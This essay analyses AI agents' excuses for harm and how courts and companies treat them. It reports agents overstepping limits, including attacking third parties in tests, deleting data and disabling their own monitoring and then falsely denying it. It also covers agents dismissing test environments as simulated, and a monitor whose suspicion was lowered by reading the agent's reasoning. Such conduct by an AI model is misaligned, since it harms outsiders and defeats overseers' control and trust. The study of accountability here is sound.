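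Opus 4.7's excuse is still weak. Gardner would ask whether its belief that it had permission was reasonable, and an unlocked door doesn't give a burglar good reason to think the owner has invited him in. The model questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays, and when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model said every time that it had none.

The same procedure should work for other excuses:

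1. Turn the excuse into a prediction of what the agent would have done without the claimed condition.
2. Restart the agent just before the harmful act, with the condition in some runs and without it in others, and change nothing else.
3. Ask separate copies of the agent about the situation, to check that the change registered.
4. Repeat this often enough to compare the two rates.
5. If the rate falls, ask whether a careful agent would have made the same mistake.

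In the Replit case, for example, someone could restart the agent with query results that showed all the customer records in place. If it ran the destructive command just as often, neither the empty results nor any panic they caused would explain the deletion.

The test can mislead because an excuse can fail it when something else would have led to the same act. For example, a driver who falls asleep in a car without brakes will crash even if you fix only one of the two problems. A replayed agent also starts from a transcript in which it has already done harm, which may make it more likely to continue.

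A model that calls the replay a simulation is correct, which is a more awkward problem. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it did this too often. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack in 60% of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in none, but the newer Claude models were also much better at recognising alignment tests. Järviniemi and colleagues think evaluators should take bad behaviour seriously even when a model calls its surroundings fake. Models sometimes call their surroundings fake in ordinary use too, as they did in 0.76% of one sample of OpenAI's internal traffic.

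They also looked at how Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. In 90% of its answers, the model pointed to a file that suggested the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers do too. It sometimes argued that the maintainer could not be real because no legitimate exercise would involve attacking a real stranger.

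Bad arguments can still persuade. Anthropic ran an automated monitor, itself a Claude model, over the transcript of its own Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic left only the actions and their results. This is unusually direct evidence that an agent's explanation can make a listener less suspicious, although the listener was a machine looking for misconduct, not a person assigning blame. The model also gave its reasons before and during the harm, whereas the Replit agent said afterwards that it had panicked. A deployer that relies on such a monitor would do well to hide the agent's reasons from it, at least on a first reading.

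### What companies call the failure

News reports of these incidents favoured the word "rogue". *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) uses it in the subheading, and TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue". Anthropic cited a "failure of operational security" and admitted that its models are not "perfectly aligned", wording that TechSpot mocked as corporate language. But companies use "rogue" too. Railway's chief executive, for example, blamed a "rogue customer AI".

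The agents were still working, far too hard, on the task they had received, so "rogue" describes them poorly. The word also leaves out whoever set the task and made the behaviour possible. AISI was more forthcoming about its own part. Dunton reports that it accepted that its design of the evaluation had partly enabled the behaviour. According to Cyber Daily, AISI also explained that it had set up the tasks wrongly, with no apparent solution, which "pushed" the models towards more transgressive solutions. It had not told them to avoid manipulating people either, because it had not been clear that "such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training". AISI thereby admitted an omission, but also passed a little of the blame to the developers who did the training. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, blamed the test set-up and called the attacks "entirely unsurprising".

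Anthropic's wording changed a good deal over the same months. Its first statement on the AISI incident, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a "broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely and named no cause. For its own incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed to a misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment". Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test to be severe overreach and dishonesty. These statements can all be true, but the first directs attention to the testing profession, the second to a supplier and the third to the model.

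ABC News reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but conceded that it had no satisfying explanation. The term makes the behavior sound like the fault of a good worker who tries too hard, which is a poor description of the false denial.

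"Hallucination", the usual word for a false statement that a model presents as fact, also makes the failure sound like something that happened to the model. A company that blames a hallucination explains what went wrong but not why it let the model answer customers unchecked.

### The computer as scapegoat

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described this problem long before chatbots in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). For example, a bank clerk might tell a customer that the computer made a mistake. Nissenbaum found it understandable that people blame the computer, because it often did help cause the error and now does work that used to belong to people who answered for it. But once listeners have this explanation, they tend to underestimate what people contributed by designing, installing or relying on the system. Those people do not have to answer for the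 error if nobody asks about their part in it.

This argument works even if the clerk is right. A true statement about a computer can still make it a scapegoat, because the problem with scapegoating is that people stop asking questions. So a company may be scapegoating its agent even if it shows that the agent did what the company says.

Nissenbaum argued that if everyone accepts that software always has bugs, the harm they cause starts to seem like no one's fault. Saying "all models hallucinate" can have the same effect. It is true, but it is also a reason to check what a model writes before customers rely on it.

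Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced the idea of agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). People launder their agency when they act through a technology and let it obscure their moral responsibility, so that others don't ask them to account for the bad results. The paper applies this idea to Facebook's automated suggestions for targeting adverts, Uber's management of its drivers, software that grades teachers, and risk scores in criminal sentencing. Unlike a responsibility gap, agency laundering involves someone who deserves the blame.

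Nissenbaum's clerk probably didn't choose the bank's computer, so she is using a scapegoat without laundering much agency of her own. But a company that connects an agent to its customers' live data, loses the data, and answers every question about that decision with "the agent panicked" is hiding behind an arrangement it chose. Arguably it doesn't even have to repeat the excuse, since letting a widely shared screenshot stand as the explanation may be enough. Replit's chief executive instead announced engineering fixes and didn't cite the agent's panic.

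Both arguments rely on examples, and neither measures how often the tactic works. Readers of the bank stories still blamed the careless developer, but those stories said explicitly what the developer had failed to do. A press statement about a rogue agent leaves that out, and nobody seems to have tested how people divide blame after reading one.

### When naming the agent's fault is an admission

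A developer could fairly object that some failures do come from the model. If Mythos 5 tends to explain away evidence that it is hurting people, saying so is accurate and useful, and a company that mentioned only misconfigured networks would be hiding that tendency. But a developer that blames the model's dispositions also admits some responsibility, because those dispositions come largely from training.

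Anthropic's September assessment is a good example. While developing Mythos 5, the company trained one version of the model with early forms of some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't properly finish a task, and one version without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and thinks that doing so probably contributed to the model's misalignment, so its explanation of the model's biased reasoning now includes its own decision.

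The same words mean something different when a deployer says them. If PocketOS says that Claude has a reckless streak, it is accusing Anthropic, and perhaps Cursor, while leaving out its own handling of the token. To admit its own fault, it would have to say that it gave a system with known faults access to data it could not do without.

Even admitting a model's faults can be convenient for its developer, since faults are easier to admit in an older product. Anthropic published its criticism of Mythos 5 alongside better results for newer models. In its simulated capture-the-flag tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Still, Anthropic replaced the July explanation with one that was less comfortable for the company.

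### Telling a diagnosis from a deflection

Whether a company's statement names the agent or the design is therefore a poor guide to whether the statement is honest. It is more useful to ask whether the company's explanation makes a prediction that could prove wrong. If over-persistence explains why OpenAI's agents interfered with their monitoring, the agents should mostly leave the monitoring alone when they can finish the job another way or give up without penalty. Anthropic ran a test of this kind on an internal research model that had attacked outsiders after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic gave the model a command for ending an impossible task, it gave up within four turns of losing the target in every replay. Calling an agent "rogue" makes no prediction that an experiment could disprove.

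A company's diagnosis should also cover its own decisions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, tried to abandon its exercise eight times but couldn't because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It then attacked a third party. Being unable to stop is about the best excuse any of these agents had, though it doesn't justify attacking someone else, and it points to a mistake by the company. A company that reported only the attack would be deflecting blame, even if everything it said were true.

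A company's remedy often reveals more than its explanation. If the company blames its agent's temperament but puts the agent back to work with the same access, it either doesn't believe its own explanation or doesn't much mind if the harm happens again.

Finally, outsiders need some way to check a company's account. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident and agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. By these standards, OpenAI's "over-persistence" is still a hypothesis, though it could become a diagnosis because it leads to a prediction that can be tested. OpenAI openly said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, but it was premature to call the behaviour "benign" before testing that prediction.

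## How courts and statutes treat an agent's excuse

When a company is sued over an agent's harmful action, the other side can demand the transcript, and a judge decides which explanations count. The company may use the agent's excuse as a defence, arguing that it isn't liable because the agent acted alone or panicked. Either side may also offer the agent's words as evidence, and a judge could let the jury read them even after rejecting the defence.

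### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known attempt at such a defence is in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the request.

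Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found all of this proved. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

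Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". That is an odd position even for human staff, since employers normally answer for what employees tell customers at work. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. This was his paraphrase of an argument that the airline hardly explained, though later accounts often attribute the phrase to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was just part of the website.

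The decision is famous but has limited weight as a precedent. A small-claims tribunal doesn't bind the courts, and the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman finds its reasoning on negligence thin. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, though it might have tried to show that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully. Sookman also mentions a report that the chatbot was not built with AI at all.

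If that report is right, *Moffatt* applies an old rule to an old kind of machine. An American appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed in *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972). The court reasoned that a computer follows only the information and directions of its programmers, so "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." Rivers relied instead on the fact that the airline had made the chatbot available to its customers. His reasoning would apply equally to a language model, even if a company argued that nobody directs one in the way *Bockhorst* describes.

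Companies have done better by defending their own conduct. *Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI did not argue that ChatGPT was confused or responsible for its own actions. A Georgia court ruled for the company in 2025, partly because it had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, and partly because the journalist hadn't believed the output.

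### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has written the result of *Moffatt* into a statute. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, according to its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), so the legislature acted before the problem arose.

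To see what the law leaves open, suppose a California warehouse stores cut flowers for a wholesaler and deploys an AI agent, developed by another company, to run its cooling system. One night the temperature sensors return blank readings, the agent shuts the cooling down, and flowers worth $40,000 spoil. When asked why, the agent writes, "The readings disappeared and I panicked." The wholesaler sues the warehouse for negligence, and the warehouse cites the agent's message in its defense.

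Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The agent fits this definition because it took in sensor readings and produced a shutdown command. The definition doesn't mention a mind, so whether the agent really panicked doesn't affect whether the law applies.

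Subdivision (b) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts reads this as covering the whole supply chain, from the company that trains the model to the business that deploys it. The warehouse would be making the forbidden argument if it said, "The agent panicked and shut the cooling down by itself, so we are not liable."

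The warehouse's lawyer would be unlikely to succeed by answering that panic is the opposite of autonomy, since someone who panics has lost control. The committee described the bill's purpose as keeping people responsible for the harm they cause, however sophisticated or autonomous their tools. Shifting responsibility from the warehouse to its software would defeat that purpose, whether or not the software's behavior resembled panic. No court seems to have interpreted the clause yet.

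Subdivision (c) of the enacted law still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The version that the committee analysed did not list these exceptions. Technet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the ban might keep out any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to those three subjects.

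Under subdivision (c)(1), the warehouse may raise any other affirmative defence and offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. It could dispute causation by showing that the compressor had already burnt out, so the flowers would have spoiled whatever the agent did. The agent's panic does not help the warehouse dispute causation. If the warehouse was careless because it had no alarm to wake the night staff, the panic is only how the missing alarm led to the loss.

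Courts will find it hard to separate what (b) bars from what (c)(1) allows when a defendant claims a superseding cause, a later event so extraordinary that the law stops blaming whoever was careless earlier. If a warehouse says a stranger hacked its sensors, it has named a separate cause, and the jury may hear about it. But calling the agent's own panic the superseding cause is the argument that (b) forbids, and a judge who allowed it would leave very little of the ban in effect.

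The warehouse will argue that the harm was unforeseeable because nobody had heard of a cooling agent panicking. The wholesaler will answer that sensors fail all the time and that software able to turn off the cooling will eventually do so at the wrong moment. The wholesaler has the better argument, because courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The warehouse also cannot use the sudden emergency doctrine to defend its earlier decision to do without an alarm, because that doctrine protects sensible responses to a crisis.

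Subdivision (c)(2) lets the warehouse offer evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", and the agent's message may help the warehouse most as such evidence. If the agent shuts down whenever readings go blank, the developer may have sold a faulty product. Suppose the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the warehouse, 40% to the developer and 10% to the wholesaler, who had ignored a text message about the sensors. The agent gets no share, as in the mock jurors' second answers. The wholesaler's award falls by 10% to $36,000. Under joint and several liability, which California applies to economic losses, the warehouse may have to pay all $36,000 and then try to recover $16,000 from the developer.

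The statute doesn't make the warehouse automatically liable, because the wholesaler still has to prove every element of negligence. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, regretted that it did nothing to make this easier. The warehouse may also have a contract that caps what it owes for spoiled goods. The law removes only one defence, so such a cap might protect a deployer far better than its agent's excuse could. Baker Botts therefore advises companies to review how their contracts with AI vendors divide the risk.

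### If the agent counted as an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer was careful. Some lawyers want to treat AI agents the same way. The wholesaler would then only need to show that the agent did what a careless night manager would have done, without finding fault with the alarm.

This approach has a drawback for victims, because it makes the agent's excuses relevant again. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, which is why the taxi company in *Cordas* won when the court cleared its driver. A warehouse that is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee could argue that the shutdown was reasonable on the information available. "Blank readings usually mean an electrical fire" would support that argument much better than "I panicked", since panic alone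 doesn't make an employee's conduct reasonable.

Employers can also escape liability when an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own. The PocketOS agent was still doing its job, though badly, so its conduct doesn't match this defence as well as the word "rogue" suggests.

American law does not yet treat software as an employee. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law published in 2006, says that a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can't be a legal agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf and under their control. "AI agent" is therefore an engineering term, and a court shouldn't assume that it has the legal meaning in a contract or a confession. However, a company that supplies the software can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant proceed on the theory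 that Workday, which sells screening software, had acted as an agent of the employers who used it.

### Liability without fault in Europe

Product liability does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer took every care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts may take into account the product's ability to keep learning after sale.

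Under these rules, a developer that says "the agent panicked" comes close to admitting the defect. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. A developer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. Research on panic-like states in language models makes this argument harder to make each year.

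The directive would not have helped Lemkin or Crane, even in Europe, because only individuals can claim and it excludes data used for professional purposes. Someone whose AI assistant erases family photographs could claim if restoring them costs money, but a car rental company that loses its bookings could not. The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers, so a business that only deploys someone else's agent is usually not covered unless it sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it.

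A German court has gone further in treating a model's words as its operator's own. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that an overview had wrongly accused a publishing house of running subscription scams under shifting names. According to the published headnotes (LG München I, 2026), the overviews are Google's own content, not mere search results. Google is therefore directly liable for false statements in them and can't use the protection European law gives to companies that host or link to other people's material.

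PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the overviews use their own wording, they contain claims found in none of the sources, and victims would have no legal remedy if courts treated the overviews like search results. The second reason matters most for excuses, because the court counted the lack of a human author against Google, while a developer might have hoped it would remove liability.

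The ruling is an interim injunction, not an award of damages. German courts can order someone to stop spreading a falsehood without finding that they were careless, so neither Google's state of mind nor its model's mattered. Google had to pay 80% of the costs, which suggests the publishers did not win on every point. The company said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker describes the wider question of how far such companies are responsible for generated text as an emerging debate.

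### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The state is seeking a court order against the practices, repayment of what people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

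The state's theory depends on foreseeability. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, removed safeguards that its public products have, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

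The complaint uses the models' unpredictability as an argument against their developer. It alleges that the models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task, "as OpenAI is well aware". Harm from unpredictable behaviour can still be foreseeable. A zoo can't predict which visitor a loose tiger will attack, but it can foresee that someone will get hurt. Every published statement that agents sometimes act recklessly makes it harder for a developer to claim that the next reckless act was unforeseeable.

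OpenAI answered that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, told the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. This answer concerns the company's own conduct and doesn't blame the agents, which it may not need to do. But most of the measures it lists came after the break-in, so they are little help in judging whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

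The suit is less than three weeks old, and no court has tested its allegations. It is also unclear whether section 1714.46 applies, because that law concerns harm "to the plaintiff." The plaintiff here is the state, but the agents broke into a private company. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) focuses on the changes the state wants a judge to impose. If the parties settle by agreeing to such changes, the court may never decide whether the attack was foreseeable.

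### Where intent still matters

The law has a gap where it requires someone to have intended the harm. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. If an agent hacks a bank when its company only wanted it to pass a test, prosecutors may find no one who intended the break-in. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who fears that an agent may commit what would be a crime if a person did it, and that "no one could be liable under current law."

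Here the company doesn't need the agent's excuse. The statute requires intent by a person, and the agent isn't one, so it makes no difference whether the agent panicked, thought the target was simulated or knew exactly what it was doing. California's ban wouldn't change this even if it applied to criminal cases, because it removes a defence, and the prosecution would still have to prove a person's intent.

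Members of Congress have proposed two ways to avoid this problem, neither of which is law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would require developers to take reasonable steps to limit their models' ability to hack, and would make them liable if they did not. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, which would leave very little room to argue about what the company could have foreseen. The Hawley-Murphy bill would leave more room for that argument, but liability under either proposal would not depend on the agent's state of mind.

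### What the chairman of the FTC thinks

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, said at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, took him to mean that such language is an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they caused. Ferguson compared an AI agent to any other tool, saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

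Ferguson also said, too broadly, that when companies claimed a system had escaped their control, the audit trails later showed it doing what it had been told. The PocketOS agent broke a written rule against destructive commands, and in the British replays Mythos 5 sometimes carried on under the heading "DO NOT ATTACK". Brinsa makes a better version of the point about PocketOS, which is that the agent exceeded its instructions but used only the access people had given it.

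The remarks are one official's view of how the agency should use its existing powers, and no rule or court decision backs them. Ferguson isn't hostile to AI developers in general. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he did not think a company was liable merely for selling something that others could misuse. Still, his views matter to companies under investigation. Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that, five days after he spoke, the agency confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

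### Whether an agent's words are hearsay

Crane described the PocketOS confession as "the agent on the record, in writing". A court would first have to decide whether to admit it as evidence. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it says is true. If a neighbour told a police officer that the night manager had panicked, the neighbour would generally have to testify in court so that the manager's lawyer could cross-examine them.

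The Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as a *person's* assertion, and several courts have concluded that a machine can't make one. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The appeals court said a marker labelled by hand would be classic hearsay, but the program had placed and labelled this one automatically, so no person had asserted anything. California's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion about red-light camera evidence in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014).

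By the same reasoning, the agent's "I panicked" isn't hearsay, because no person wrote it. If the night manager had sent that message, a court would have to find an exception to the hearsay rule before the jury could read it as proof of panic. The agent's message needs no exception, which is strange because the manager would be in a much better position to know whether they had panicked.

A lawyer who wants to exclude the message can argue that these precedents concern a different sort of machine. A map marker depends on coordinates and a camera records light, whereas a language model has learned from human writing how people account for their mistakes. The user's question may also have supplied the answer, as when Lemkin's question contained an accusation that the agent mostly echoed. A judge could treat the question as hearsay and the answer as machine output, even though the answer means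 little without the question.

The American law professor Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that machine outputs can mislead a jury for many of the same reasons that human statements can, and that the hearsay rule is a poor way to deal with this. A program cannot take an oath, so Roth suggested other tests, such as letting the opposing side examine the program and its earlier outputs. Unlike a human witness, an AI agent can also be restarted from a saved transcript, so lawyers could ask it the same question in neutral words, or a hundred times.

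### Whether they count as the company's admission

Plaintiffs like admissions because the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a party's own statements when the other side offers them, or statements by the party's agent or employee about matters within their job. An Air Canada representative made an ordinary admission of this kind by writing to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal could accept evidence that a court might exclude, so it didn't need to classify the statement.

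An AI agent's confession doesn't fit this rule easily. Software isn't an agent in the legal sense, and the rule covers only statements, which courts say a machine can't make. This usually doesn't matter to the plaintiff, because a message that isn't a statement isn't hearsay either, but it does matter to the company. If a court decided that AI agents can make statements, the wholesaler could offer "I panicked" against the warehouse as the words of the warehouse's agent. The warehouse couldn't offer the same words in its own favor, because the rule only admits statements that a party offers against its opponent. The exception for a speaker's state of mind wouldn't help, since it covers what someone feels at the time and not a later memory of having panicked.

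In the PocketOS case, Crane used the agent's confession against Cursor, but PocketOS had deployed the agent. Cursor's lawyers could argue that if the agent spoke for anyone, it spoke for PocketOS, which would make the admission PocketOS's own.

A company can remove these doubts by adopting the agent's account. If the warehouse's manager forwards the message to the wholesaler and writes "This is what happened", the explanation becomes the company's own statement, and the wholesaler can use all of it against the company. Executives' own remarks are also easier to use as evidence. Masad's post calling the Replit deletion unacceptable would be an admission under any reading of the rule. The safeguards he announced probably couldn't be used to prove fault, because federal courts exclude evidence of later repairs for that purpose so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

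### Reliability and proposed Rule 707

Even if the hearsay rule doesn't apply, the judge may still exclude the message, because whoever offers evidence has to show that it is what they claim it is. A log or a genuine screenshot can show that the agent wrote "I panicked". But to use those words as proof that it did panic, the wholesaler would have to show that the process that produced them gives accurate results. No developer has shown that for an agent's account of its own state, and the evidence on leading questions suggests that none could do so yet.

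Judges can also exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. An agent's first-person confession is a good candidate for exclusion. Jurors know that people seldom confess to things they haven't done, and they may give an agent's confession the same weight as a person's, even though models readily apologise for things that never happened.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold some machine output to the stricter standard for expert testimony. It would apply when a party offers the output without an expert and the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The output would have to be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that suit the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal courts' rules committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025. Under the timetable for federal rules,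 it can't take effect before December 2027.

It is unclear whether Rule 707 would cover an agent's excuse. A night manager who says "I panicked" is describing his own experience, which takes no expertise. If the agent's message is equivalent, the rule would not apply. But if the agent writes that blank sensor readings trigger its shutdown procedure, it is diagnosing a fault in a complicated system, which is work for an expert. It seems more sensible to treat both messages as expert claims, because a claim that a language model panicked is a claim about what happened inside the software. A court might disagree, and the most human-sounding explanations would then get the least scrutiny.

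### Nearest rulings

No published ruling seems to have weighed an AI agent's own explanation of harm that it caused. Two decisions about chatbots come close.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York judge considered testimony from an expert witness who had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation. The judge entered the same question three times and got three slightly different figures. He then asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, and it answered that experts should verify them. He took this answer as a further reason for caution, without asking whether Copilot's account of itself was any more reliable than its arithmetic. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence so that the court can hold a hearing on its reliability.

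In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer had filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and got the answer that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Both cases concern a chatbot's claims about its own accuracy, not an excuse, but neither judge accepted the chatbot's output as a substitute for checking by a person.

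### The same excuse as a warning and as proof

A plaintiff can sometimes use an agent's excuse without arguing that it is true. Suppose the warehouse agent had also shut down the cooling in March. The staff noticed in time, and the agent wrote, "The readings disappeared and I panicked." The staff restarted the cooling but changed nothing else. In June the agent shut it down again, and the flowers spoiled.

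The wholesaler can offer the March message to show that the warehouse had notice of the danger. For this purpose, it matters only that the staff had read that the agent shuts down the cooling when readings disappear, not whether the agent panicked. The judge can tell the jury to consider the message only as a warning. The wholesaler would still have to prove that someone responsible saw it and that the two shutdowns were alike. The June message can't show notice because it came after the flowers had spoiled. Lemkin and Crane would have faced the same limit with their agents' confessions, since each came after the only deletion in dispute.

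If the wholesaler offers the June message as proof of why the agent acted, the dispute is about whether the message is reliable. An expert could restart the agent 20 times with blank readings and 20 times with normal ones. If it shuts down in 18 of the runs with blank readings and one of the runs with normal ones, the wholesaler has good evidence of a defect, and the agent's message adds little. The warehouse would use the same result against the developer.

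Suppose the agent turns off the cooling in 18 of 20 runs either way. The message is wrong about the cause, and the warehouse could probably persuade the judge to exclude it. But the warehouse would then have to explain to the jury why it gave control of the cooling to software that turns it off for no apparent reason.
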